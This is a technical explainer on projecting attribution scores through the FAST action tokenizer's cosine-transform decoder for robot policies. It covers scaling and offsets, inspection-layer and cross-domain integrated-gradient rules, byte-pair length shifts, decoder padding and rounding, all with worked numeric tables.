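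## Projecting scores through the discrete cosine transform

FAST's decoder ends with a fixed cosine transform and some rescaling, which involve only multiplying by constants and adding. A researcher who knows how much an image region changed each coefficient can therefore calculate the change in every timestep-joint cell. The researcher must first work out which coefficients each token stands for, and FAST's merged tokens complicate that step.

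### The transform and its inverse

Consider one action dimension of a chunk, with normalized values a₀, …, a_{H−1} at its H timesteps. The orthonormal discrete cosine transform turns them into H coefficients:

$$c_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} B_{tk}\, a_t, \qquad B_{tk} = w_k \cos\frac{\pi k (2t+1)}{2H}$$

where w₀ = √(1/H) and w_k = √(2/H) for every other k. The inverse rebuilds the motion from the coefficients:

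$$a_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} B_{tk}\, c_k$$

Both formulas use the same table of numbers, B, but one sums over timesteps and the other over coefficients. The same table works for both because the weights w_k make the cosine patterns orthonormal, meaning that the squares of each pattern's H values add up to 1, and multiplying two different patterns value by value and adding the products gives 0. In matrix notation, BᵀB = I, so the inverse of B is its transpose, which is B with its rows and columns swapped.

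FAST's published code, *processing action tokenizer*, calls the transform in SciPy, a numerical library for Python, and requests this normalization for both encoding and decoding. SciPy's documentation gives the same inverse formula. With H = 4, the patterns are:

| Pattern | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| k = 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
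| k = 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| k = 3 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

A joint command that rises through 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 has the DCT coefficients 0.90, −0.54, 0.00 and 0.01. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 9, −5, 0 and 0.

### What each coefficient contributes to the motion

The inverse is a sum, so each of its terms is the contribution of one coefficient to one timestep:

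$$M_{t,k} = B_{tk}\, c_k, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} M_{t,k} = a_t$$

In the example, the decoder divides 9 and −5 by 10 and computes:

| Contribution | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0 (value 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient 1 (value −0.5) | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Decoded motion | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The contributions add up exactly to the decoded motion, which differs slightly from the original values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 because of rounding.

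The choice of attribution method hardly matters here because this part of the decoder has no nonlinear functions, which cause the disagreements between methods described earlier. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) notes that for a weighted sum without a constant term, basic relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give each input a score equal to its weight times its value, provided that the baseline is zero.

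The motion in the example starts slowly because the two patterns partly cancel at the beginning, and speeds up because they reinforce each other at the end. Any timing in a decoded chunk comes from this kind of cancellation, so a credit map has to preserve the signs of the scores.

### What an input contributes to each timestep

Let s_k be the change that an input causes in coefficient k, such as the difference between its expected value with the cup's handle in view and with the handle blurred. The input's effect on timestep t is then

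$$S_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} B_{tk}\, s_k$$

This applies the inverse transform to the changes instead of the coefficients. It also works for pixel scores, because each decoded value is a weighted sum of coefficients and, under the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, the scores for a weighted sum are the same weighted sum of the individual scores. Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal with a fixed replacement all satisfy the axiom. For these methods, projecting the coefficient scores gives the same map as attributing each timestep directly.

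The sum must include coefficients that are zero in the chosen chunk, because the handle may be the reason a coefficient is zero. In that case, the coefficient's score isn't zero.

Suppose the handle raises coefficient 0 by 0.5, lowers coefficient 1 by 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged:

| Score | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From coefficient 0 (+0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
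| From coefficient 1 (−0.4) | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Signed projection | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Absolute values of both rows, added | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

According to the signed projection, the handle has almost no effect on the first timestep and its largest effect on the last. Adding absolute values instead gives the first timestep as much credit as the last, and all the credit at the first step is spurious. Taking the absolute values of the two scores but keeping the signs in B gives 0.51, 0.36, 0.14 and −0.01, which is the correct map reversed in time.

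Many published attribution scores are never negative, including the squared action changes of Zhang and colleagues and the gradient magnitudes that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compute for STAR. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, describe a relevance-propagation rule that keeps only positive signals and therefore produces only positive scores. They combine it with a second rule to get cleaner heatmaps, in which contradictory relevance cancels out. Cancelling it is reasonable for a final heatmap, but here the contradictory relevance determines the timing.

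The safe order is to project first and take absolute values afterwards. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) does this to explain image, audio and volume classifiers in terms of wavelets, which are short oscillating patterns. It multiplies the gradient at the input by the Jacobian of the inverse wavelet transform, then takes the absolute value of the product. The resulting map shows the strength of each wavelet's influence, but it cannot be projected back onto pixels.

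A signed score can also have the wrong sign for the projection. If the handle makes a token for −4 more likely, the token's log-probability score is positive, but the expected coefficient falls. The projection must use the sign of the change in the expected coefficient.

The timestep scores in the example add up to 1.0 and the coefficient scores to 0.1. This is not an error, since every pattern except the constant one sums to zero over the chunk, and therefore

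$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} S_t = \sqrt{H}\, s_0$$

If the commands are joint velocities, the sum on the left is proportional to the change in how far the joint turns during the chunk. The sum depends only on coefficient 0. The score on coefficient 1 determines when the extra movement happens, so adding it to the score on coefficient 0 would mix timing with distance.

### Why gradients use the transpose

So far the scores have been changes in the coefficients. A researcher may instead have gradients, which describe how sensitive some later quantity is to the motion. Let F be the distance between the gripper and the cup at the end of the chunk, and let g_t = ∂F/∂a_t be its slope with respect to the command at timestep t. A small change in coefficient k changes the command at timestep t by B_{tk} times as much, so the chain rule gives

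$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_k} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} B_{tk}\, g_t$$

The transpose Bᵀ converts a gradient from timesteps to coefficients, and the inverse B⁻¹ converts the motion itself. The two matrices generally differ, for the same reason that lengths and slopes convert differently when units change. Going from metres to centimetres multiplies the value of a length by 100 but divides a slope by 100, so 3 per metre becomes 0.03 per centimetre. Under orthonormal scaling, Bᵀ = B⁻¹, so the same matrix converts both motion and gradients.

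Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) extended relevance propagation to wavelets in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*. Their general rule uses the transpose of the synthesis operator, the matrix that rebuilds the signal from its coefficients. For the orthonormal discrete wavelet transform, that transpose is the forward transform. The continuous wavelet transform has more coefficients than the signal has samples and isn't orthonormal, so they had to construct a matching synthesis operator before applying the rule.

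The cosine transform has the same pitfall, because authors write it in several ways. Chan and Kao describe FAST's transform as

$$\hat{A}_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\Big(t+\tfrac12\Big)k\right)$$

This has no weights w_k. The patterns are still perpendicular to one another, but the constant pattern's squares add up to H and those of the others to H/2. The correct inverse is therefore

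$$A_t = \frac{1}{H}\hat{A}_0 + \frac{2}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\hat{A}_k \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\Big(t+\tfrac12\Big)k\right)$$

Using the transpose instead gives every pattern a weight of 1. The constant pattern then counts twice as much as it should relative to the others, and no overall rescaling can fix that. Chan and Kao decoded tokens with the actual tokenizer, so their experiments don't depend on the formula, but a projection matrix copied from it would be wrong.

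The next table shows how three such mistakes change the handle's scores. Each row sums to 1 after rescaling, so the rows differ only in shape.

| Calculation | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct projection | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Cosines without weights, applied to FAST's scores | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Transpose of the unweighted formula, applied to scores in its own units | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
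| SciPy's default inverse, applied to FAST's scores | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The last mistake is easy to make because SciPy, according to its documentation, uses orthonormal scaling only when the programmer requests it. Its default transform and inverse are consistent with each other, but FAST's coefficients come from the orthonormal version. All three wrong maps look plausible because the credit still rises towards the end of the chunk. A researcher can avoid them by building B from the decoder itself, setting each coefficient to 1 in turn with the rest at 0 and recording the output.

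### Scale, range and offset

A FAST policy predicts integers, and the robot needs commands in physical units. The decoder divides each integer by the quantization scale γ, which is 10 by default, and applies the inverse transform. The instructions that Pertsch and colleagues published with the tokenizer ask users to normalize their chunks beforehand, so the tokenizer's output is normalized too, and a separate step must convert it back to physical units. If p₁ and p₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of action dimension d in the training data, let r_d = p₉₉ − p₁ be the range and m_d = (p₁ + p₉₉)/2 its midpoint. The whole path from an integer q_{k,d} to a command is then

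$$A_{t,d} = m_d + \frac{r_d}{2\gamma}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} B_{tk}\, q_{k,d}$$

Raising the integer for coefficient 0 by one raises the normalized command at every timestep by 0.014 in a chunk of 50 timesteps, and would raise it by 0.05 in a chunk of four. Coefficient scores from policies with different chunk lengths are therefore not comparable until the researcher projects them.

The factor r_d/(2γ) means that the decoder isn't orthonormal, even though the transform is. Multiplying by (r_d/2γ)Bᵀ converts a gradient with respect to the commands into one with respect to the integers, whereas converting a change in the commands into a change in the integers requires (2γ/r_d)Bᵀ. Confusing the two factors causes an error of a factor of 100 for a dimension with a range of 2 and 1,600 for one with a range of 0.5. This distorts comparisons between dimensions but doesn't affect the timing within each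 dimension.

The offset m_d doesn't depend on any coefficient, so it cancels when the researcher compares two decoded chunks and doesn't change an input's measured effect on the motion. It matters when the researcher calculates how much each coefficient contributed to a command, because the contributions add up to A_{t,d} − m_d. The contributions account for the difference between the command and a baseline chunk in which all coefficients are zero. That baseline equals the midpoint of the training range at every timestep.

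Whether the midpoint is a sensible baseline depends on what the dimension controls. For a velocity with percentiles of −1 and 1, the midpoint is 0, which means no motion. With percentiles of −0.96 and 0.86, it is −0.05, a slow drift. For an absolute joint angle, it is a fixed pose that may be far from the robot's current one. Suppose a joint is at a normalized angle of 0.6 and a four-step chunk keeps it there. Coefficient 0 is then 1.2 and contributes 0.6 to each timestep, so the coefficient gets substantial credit even though the joint doesn't move.

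A better baseline in this case is a chunk that holds the current angle a_now. Its only nonzero coefficient is c′₀ = √H · a_now, and the contributions become

$$M_{t,k} = \frac{r_d}{2}\, B_{tk}\,(c_k - c'_k)$$

The offset has disappeared from the calculation, and a joint that holds still gets no credit.

**The range** r_d determines how credit compares across action dimensions. Suppose an arm takes velocity commands, and the handle has the scores from the earlier example, +0.5 and −0.4, for both the wrist and the shoulder. The wrist's training range is 2 rad/s and the shoulder's is 0.5 rad/s. The wrist is 0.15 m from the fingertip and the shoulder is 0.8 m from it.

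| Effect at the last timestep | Wrist | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized units | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Joint speed | 0.51 rad/s | 0.13 rad/s |
| Fingertip speed | 0.08 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The effect is equal for the two joints in normalized units, four times as large for the wrist in joint speed, and slightly larger for the shoulder in fingertip speed (assuming both joints move the fingertip at a right angle to the arm). Normalized units measure the effect relative to each joint's usual commands, while fingertip speed measures how much the hand moves. A claim that an image region mattered more for the wrist than for the shoulder is therefore incomplete without the unit.

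None of these units provides a natural way to compare a gripper opening with a rotation. Some pipelines also leave the gripper unnormalized, so its factor r_d/2 becomes 1 and its offset becomes 0. A dimension that never varied in training has a range of zero, so its credit is zero in physical units, although it may look real in normalized units.

The percentiles must come from the statistics the policy ran with. A fine-tuned policy may use statistics from its pretraining data or from its new dataset, and the same integers produce different motions under each.

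### Virtual inspection layers

Researchers who explain time-series models have faced the reverse problem. Their attribution methods score individual samples of a recording, although the informative feature may be a frequency. In an example from Vielhaben and colleagues, a network classified speakers' sex from raw sound. The relevance scores were spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording. After the scores were converted to frequencies, they were concentrated on a fundamental between 180 and 200 Hz and its harmonics, which are typical of female voices.

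Their method places two extra layers in front of the trained network f. One transforms the recording into frequencies and the other transforms it back:

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The output is unchanged, so nobody has to retrain the network, but the frequencies now exist as an intermediate layer to which relevance can propagate. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a virtual inspection layer. If sample n has relevance R_n, value x_n and contributions B_{nk}y_k from the components y_k, each component receives a share of R_n in proportion to its contribution:

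$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{B_{nk}\, y_k}{x_n}\, R_n = y_k \sum_n B_{nk}\, \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

Total relevance is conserved, because the contributions to each sample add up to x_n:

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n} \sum_k B_{nk}\, y_k = \sum_n R_n$$

The rule requires relevance of the form R_n = x_n g_n, with g_n finite, which most propagation rules guarantee. The ratio R_n/x_n then recovers g_n, which acts as a gradient. In effect, the rule converts g by the transpose and multiplies the result by the component's value. It also assumes a baseline of zero. If a sample is zero, Vielhaben and colleagues set its ratio to zero, and in practice they add a small constant to the denominator. This constant would matter more for robot commands than for sound, because robot commands are often close to zero, for instance when a joint pauses. Saving the gradients is safer because it avoids the division.

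### Cross-domain integrated gradients

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, reach the same place from integrated gradients. They calculate the gradients with respect to the transformed input z = T(x), along a straight line from the transformed baseline ẑ = T(x̂). For a real-valued transform such as the cosine transform, the score is

$$IG_k = (z_k - \hat{z}_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{\hat z + \alpha(z-\hat z)} d\alpha$$

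The transform has to be invertible and differentiable in both directions, but it doesn't have to be linear. Completeness still holds. For complex-valued transforms such as the Fourier transform, a version of the method uses twice the real part of the complex derivative times z_k − ẑ_k. The method also allows baselines that are hard to define sample by sample, such as the same recording without one frequency. For a robot, the corresponding baseline would be the same motion without its fastest component.

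Kechris and colleagues show that for the Fourier transform, their scores equal those of a virtual inspection layer applied to ordinary integrated gradients. The argument depends on linearity. A linear transform turns a straight line in time into a straight line in frequency, and its Jacobian is the same at every point of the line, so the entries B_{nk} can move outside the integral:

$$IG_k = (z_k - \hat z_k)\sum_n B_{nk}\,\frac{IG_n}{x_n - \hat x_n}$$

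With a zero baseline, this is Vielhaben and colleagues' rule. The equivalence requires a linear transform, the same baseline and path in both domains, and samples that all differ from their baseline values. If a sample equals its baseline value, the ratio is undefined, although the average gradient it represents still exists. The equivalence doesn't extend to nonlinear transforms because they generally turn a straight line in one domain into a curve in the other.

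The same derivation works for the cosine transform and is simpler because the coefficients are real. The cosine version omits the factor of 2 in the published Fourier formula because its frequencies don't occur in mirrored pairs. Most frequencies in the Fourier transform of a real signal do, and the factor is correct only for an entry that represents both members of a pair, so applying it to the full Fourier spectrum would double the total. The two papers give the phase opposite signs, but this doesn't affect the cosine version, which has no phases.

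Mathematically equivalent methods can still give different results in practice. In a benchmark on recordings of spoken digits, where lower scores mean more faithful explanations, Kechris and colleagues list 0.252 for integrated gradients with a virtual inspection layer and 0.19 for their own method. When the task was to identify the speaker's gender, the virtual inspection layer did better, with 0.428 against 0.446. They took the figures for the virtual inspection layer from another paper, so the gaps probably reflect differences in implementation rather than in the methods.

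The paper's strongest evidence that the domain matters comes from a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time samples. Deleting random frequencies changed it by 9. A pulse is nearly periodic, so a few frequencies contain most of it, while any 3% of the samples contain little. The comparison therefore depends on both how compactly each domain represents a pulse and how good the scores are. It doesn't imply that frequencies would explain a robot's motion better than timesteps.

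### Using these rules on a robot policy

In both methods, the time series is the input to a function with a single output, and the scores divide that output among frequencies or samples, so the totals match across domains. In a robot policy, the coefficients are outputs, and each has its own score for the handle. The projection S_t = Σ_k B_{tk}s_k converts effects on one set of outputs into effects on another, and there is no total to divide or conserve. Applying the inspection-layer rule to the handle's scores would force the timestep scores to add up to 0.1 instead of 1.0.

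The inspection-layer rule is the right one for dividing a quantity computed from the motion, such as the final distance between gripper and cup, among cells or among coefficients. However, it fails for sparse codes like FAST when used to convert credit from coefficients back to cells. For example, if F is the last command, 0.78, in the decoded motion 0.12, 0.31, 0.59 and 0.78 from above, all the credit belongs to the last timestep. The rule correctly divides this credit into 0.45 for coefficient 0 and 0.33 for coefficient 1. Applying the rule in reverse should return all of it to the last timestep, but instead gives the four timesteps −0.02, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.53.

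The total is still 0.78, but about a third of the credit has moved to earlier timesteps. Coefficients 2 and 3 are zero, and relevance propagation always gives zero relevance to a zero-valued coefficient, as Frehr and colleagues note. But the last command is sensitive to both, with gradients of 0.50 and −0.27, and the relevance scores don't include this information. If the researcher converts the four gradients instead, the result is exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1. This failure illustrates Sundararajan and colleagues' general criticism that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Here the two networks differ only in whether they contain the transform and its inverse.

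### What "exactly invertible" covers

Pertsch and colleagues describe every operation in FAST's pipeline as easily invertible, by which they mean that a decoder can quickly turn tokens back into actions. Their rounding step still discards information about the original motion. For attribution, exact invertibility refers to something narrower, the map between the H signed coefficient scores and the H timestep scores of one action dimension:

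$$S = B\,s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s = B^{\top} S$$

The conversion loses nothing in either direction, whatever the policy, image or motion. But exactness doesn't guarantee that the original relevance scores are right, so the converted scores can still highlight the wrong frequencies. This happened in an experiment by Frehr and colleagues, who trained a network to recognize telephone keypad tones, each defined by two known frequencies, in recordings that could also contain up to four irrelevant frequencies. They converted the network's relevance scores with a virtual inspection layer. On average, 84% of the two highest-scoring entries were correct, compared with 97% for a method that learned directly which entries the network needed.

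An error in one coefficient's score spreads across the whole chunk. Suppose an attribution method detects the handle's +0.5 effect on coefficient 0 but misses its −0.4 effect on coefficient 1. The projection then gives 0.25 at every timestep, and the handle appears to affect the whole motion evenly instead of its end. Converting these scores back to coefficients would return exactly +0.5 and 0, so a round trip through the transform wouldn't reveal the error.

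## Why rounding and byte-pair merging make FAST only partly linear

The cosine projection takes a score for each coefficient, but attribution methods score a FAST policy's tokens, and one token often stands for several coefficients of different joints. Splitting a fixed token sequence into its coefficients is exact. Predicting the effect of changing a token is harder, because under byte-pair encoding each coefficient's place in the table depends on the lengths of all earlier tokens.

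### From a vocabulary entry to coefficients

Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from the flattened training chunks. It starts with one token for each integer, then repeatedly adds a token for the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary is full. New tokens can be merged again, so a common run of zeros can become one token. Each token therefore stands for a fixed sequence of integers, and the decoder first replaces every token with its sequence.

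Nothing in the run specifies where it belongs. The decoder joins the runs into one list and cuts the list into rows of D integers, one row per frequency. If ℓ_m is the number of integers in token m, then integer j of token n (with j counted from zero) has the index

$$i = j + \sum_{m<n} \ell_m$$

Counting from zero, the coefficient at index i has frequency ⌊i/D⌋ and belongs to action dimension (i mod D) + 1, where D is the number of action dimensions. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) identifies the conflict in this design: each index has a fixed meaning, but tokens fill varying numbers of indices.

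Take a robot with two joints and chunks of two timesteps. Each joint has one coefficient for its mean and one for its slope. A positive slope coefficient makes the command fall from the first timestep to the second. Suppose the policy generates ⟨3 0⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩, where the angle brackets enclose each token's run. The values fill the table in the order joint 1 mean, joint 2 mean, joint 1 slope, joint 2 slope. Dividing by FAST's scale of 10 and applying the inverse transform gives each token's contribution in normalized units:

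| Token | Joint 1, t = 0 | Joint 1, t = 1 | Joint 2, t = 0 | Joint 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3 0⟩ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨1⟩ | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨−1⟩ | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Decoded motion | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

These contributions are exact and add up to the decoded motion. The same calculation works for any valid FAST sequence, however many joints a token spans. In the shirt-folding data of Pertsch and colleagues, an average token covers 13.2 coefficients and the robot has 14 action dimensions, so a typical token may include coefficients from nearly every dimension.

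Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, found that the released software merges bytes, not whole integers. The encoder turns each integer into a text character, and characters with a code of 128 or more take up two bytes. If the smallest integer in the training data is −200, a coefficient of 0 becomes character 200, and a token boundary can fall between its two bytes, so that neither token contains the whole coefficient. Lee and colleagues count such a coefficient towards the token with the first byte, which gives the right length for every sequence. For attribution, it is safer to treat the two tokens as one unit.

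Leaving out byte-pair encoding would remove these problems, since every token would be one coefficient at a fixed place. Pertsch and colleagues trained policies without it for table bussing and shirt folding. These policies did better than policies with binned tokens but worse than policies with merging. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the worse performance to hundreds of repeated zeros, which dilute the learning signal. Generating the zeros one by one also slows the robot down.

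### When a replacement changes the length

If a researcher replaces ⟨3 0⟩ with ⟨5 0⟩, the mean coefficient of joint 1 rises by 2 and no other coefficient changes. The projection correctly predicts an increase of 0.14 in both of joint 1's cells. FAST's decoder is linear as long as every token keeps its length, because each cell is then a weighted sum of the integers.

Replacing ⟨3 0⟩ with ⟨3⟩ looks like an even smaller change, because the only value lost is a zero. But the list is now 3, 1, −1:

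| Sequence | Joint 1 mean | Joint 2 mean | Joint 1 slope | Joint 2 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3 0⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩ | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ⟨3⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩ | 3 | 1 | −1 | missing |

Joint 1's slope has become joint 2's mean, joint 2's slope has become joint 1's slope, and the last position is empty. A projection of the first token's own coefficients would predict no change.

If a replacement token decodes to δ more integers than the original, every later integer moves δ places along the list. It keeps its action dimension only if δ is a multiple of D, and even then it moves to another frequency. The token's effect therefore depends on the values of all later tokens, so no fixed column of a Jacobian can represent it.

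### What decoders do with the wrong number of coefficients

FAST's processor code, *processing_action_tokenizer.py* by KarlP, accepts a list only if it fills the table exactly. Otherwise it prints an error message and replaces the table with zeros. The inverse transform turns that table into a chunk of zeros. This chunk is the midpoint baseline from the previous section, and it doesn't always keep the robot still.

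Other decoders repair the list. The port of π0-FAST by LeRobot (2025), an open-source robotics library, pads short lists with zeros and truncates long ones, and the commit that added it, *Support for PI0+FAST*, makes this the default. (The port also normalizes actions by their mean and standard deviation, so a zero chunk there means the average training action.) The next table compares the results for the example:

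| Sequence and treatment | Joint 1, t = 0 | Joint 1, t = 1 | Joint 2, t = 0 | Joint 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| First token ⟨3⟩, zeros for the whole table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First token ⟨3⟩, padded | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| First token ⟨3 0 0⟩, truncated | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Padding reverses joint 1's motion in time, and truncation reverses joint 2's. With FAST's default, the measured effect is the loss of the entire motion, as it would be for any other token whose replacement produces the wrong length. A removal study that doesn't check for failed decoding would attribute the whole chunk to each of these tokens.

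Engineers disagree about padding. In *Action Decoding Errors*, a user, kiddyna, reported 12 tokens that expanded to 33 values instead of 35. A reply from Physical Intelligence describes padding and truncation as workable, since the early tokens determine the overall shape of the motion and are usually the most accurate. The reply still defends the strict check, because a bad prediction could send the robot flying. *OAT* rejects padding because values shift between joints.

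Both arguments are correct, but for different errors. If the policy stops early and only the last tokens are missing, padding keeps every existing coefficient in place and only high-frequency components are lost. If an early token causes the wrong length, nearly the whole table shifts. The two cases can't be told apart by the total coefficient count.

A sequence can decode to the correct number of values and still put them in the wrong places. The sequence ⟨3⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩ ⟨0⟩ has four values and passes the strict check, but it produces the same shifted motion as padding. The total also doesn't determine the table's shape. Pertsch and colleagues note that the tokenizer saves the number of timesteps and action dimensions when it encodes a chunk. A tokenizer that last encoded chunks of 7 timesteps by 14 dimensions would accept the 98 values of a 14-by-7 chunk and put most of them in the wrong cells.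 Researchers can avoid this error by passing both numbers explicitly.

Decoding failures are common in some policies. *ReAT* found that all sequences encoded from expert motions decoded, but 263 of 300 sequences sampled from the policy failed, slightly more than under greedy decoding. In *SHAPE* (2026), which tests a policy with chunks of 64 timesteps by 55 dimensions, 15% of greedy sequences for robot data were invalid. Physical Intelligence's reply describes errors as occasional in a trained policy and frequent errors as a sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. This is hard to reconcile with ReAT's result, because its test data were held-out demonstrations of the task the policy had learned. The failure rate has to be measured for each policy before a substitution study begins.

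Lee and colleagues prevent the problem during generation. They compute in advance which coefficient counts the policy can still reach with its remaining tokens, and at each step they block any token that would make the correct total unreachable. Every sequence then decodes, including those the policy continues after a replacement. But the method doesn't prevent shifts, and it changes the token probabilities whenever it blocks an option, so the attributions describe the constrained policy. Lee and colleagues also encode the two halves of a chunk separately, so a shift stays within one half and a token in the second half has no direct effect on the first.

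### Dividing a token's score among its coefficients

Suppose the policy is choosing the first token in the two-joint example. Its options, with the cup's handle blurred and in view, are:

| Token | Probability, handle blurred | Probability, handle in view |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨3 0⟩ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ⟨3 2⟩ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ⟨−1 0⟩ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The handle doubles the probability of ⟨3 0⟩, so its log-probability score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. To project this score, a researcher must first decide how to split it between joint 1's mean and joint 2's.

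**Equal shares** give each coefficient 0.35. This method needs only the token's length, but it assumes that the input affected all the coefficients equally. For a token with 50 zeros, it spreads the score across several frequencies and possibly every joint.

**Shares by contribution** divide the score in proportion to the size of each coefficient, and so to how much motion it produces. Joint 1, with a coefficient of 3, gets the full 0.69, and joint 2, with a coefficient of 0, gets nothing. This split describes how the token moves the robot but doesn't show how the handle influenced the token.

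**Re-scoring** uses the policy's output probabilities to measure how the handle changed each coefficient. The probability that joint 1's mean is 3 is 0.9 with or without the handle, since two of the tokens begin with 3. The probability that joint 2's mean is 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the handle. The handle therefore influenced joint 2, by preventing a movement, and sharing by contribution gives all the credit to the wrong joint.

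The shares computed from re-scored log-probabilities still depend on which joint is scored first, because the two coefficients aren't independent. Scoring joint 1 first, and then joint 2 given joint 1's value, gives shares of 0 for joint 1 and 0.69 for joint 2. The opposite order gives 0.11 for joint 1 and 0.59 for joint 2. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.05 and 0.64.

Using expected coefficients avoids the division. Joint 1's expected mean coefficient is 2.6 with and without the handle, while joint 2's falls from 1.0 to 0.2. This change of −0.8 has the sign and units required for the projection, and it lowers joint 2's command by 0.06 at both timesteps.

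| Rule | Joint 1 mean | Joint 2 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shares by contribution | 0.69 | 0 |
| Re-scoring, joint 1 first | 0 | 0.69 |
| Re-scoring, joint 2 first | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Change in expected coefficient | 0 | −0.8 |

The calculation is simple here because all three tokens contain two integers. When tokens differ in length, the options at one position fill different numbers of places, so the expected coefficient at a given place depends on whole sequences. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many complete sequences for each of the two inputs, expanding them into coefficient tables, and averaging the tables entry by entry. The researcher can then apply the cosine projection to the difference between the two averages, which also includes the handle's influence through later tokens.

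The main drawback of sampling is that it is slow. π0-FAST needed about 750 milliseconds per chunk in tests by Pertsch and colleagues, so generating 100 samples one at a time for each of two inputs would take two and a half minutes per image patch. Some sampled sequences are also invalid, and discarding them restricts the average to motions that the policy happens to encode correctly. In ReAT's check, this would have left 37 of 300 sampled sequences.

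### What rounding removes

FAST rounds only when it encodes a motion. A running policy generates integers and the decoder uses them as they are, so rounding adds no error to the attribution of an executed command. Rounding does affect what the tokens can express and what the policy can learn from demonstrations.

At a scale of 10, coefficients are multiples of 0.1, and all motions whose coefficients round to the same integers share one code. The command 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 from the previous section and its decoded version 0.12, 0.31, 0.59, 0.78 are two of them. Rounding changes each coefficient by at most 0.05. Because the transform is orthonormal, the squared errors of one dimension's coefficients and of its timesteps have the same sum, so with coefficient errors ε_k and timestep errors e_t,

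$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \varepsilon_k^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\gamma} = 0.05$$

Lee and colleagues report mean squared errors for 400-millisecond chunks that correspond to typical errors of about 0.017 on LIBERO and 0.022 on DROID. The one exception to the bound is that KarlP's encoder raises any integer below the smallest one in its training data to that minimum, so an unusually strong negative coefficient can be off by much more.

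Errors of this size can add up when each command is a small movement relative to the current position. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has its own tokenizer, encoded and decoded LIBERO demonstrations with FAST. Individual actions were accurate to within 1 mm, but the position drifted by about 40 mm per episode, and replaying the decoded motions succeeded 90% of the time.

Rounding can erase or enlarge an influence smaller than one rounding step. Suppose that in a demonstration, the sight of the handle raises a joint's command by 0.01 at each of four timesteps, which raises coefficient 0 by 0.02. If the coefficient goes from 0.90 to 0.92, both values round to 9 and the tokens are identical. If it goes from 0.94 to 0.96, the integer changes from 9 to 10, and the decoded command rises by 0.05 at every timestep, five times the true influence. Over many demonstrations with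 different starting values, the average change in the decoded command is roughly equal to the true influence. A policy trained on these demonstrations could learn to give the higher integer slightly more probability when the handle is in view. The influence would then change the expected coefficient, but rarely the most probable token.

Rounding is most likely to remove short influences. Consider a joint that holds still at zero for 50 timesteps. A constant change across all 50 timesteps goes entirely into coefficient 0, so it survives rounding if it is larger than 0.007. A change at a single timestep spreads over all 50 coefficients, none of which receives more than a fifth of it, so it must exceed 0.25, an eighth of the normalized range, before any coefficient rounds to a nonzero value. A brief correction just before the gripper touches the cup may therefore be missing from the tokens,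 in which case no attribution method can recover it from them.

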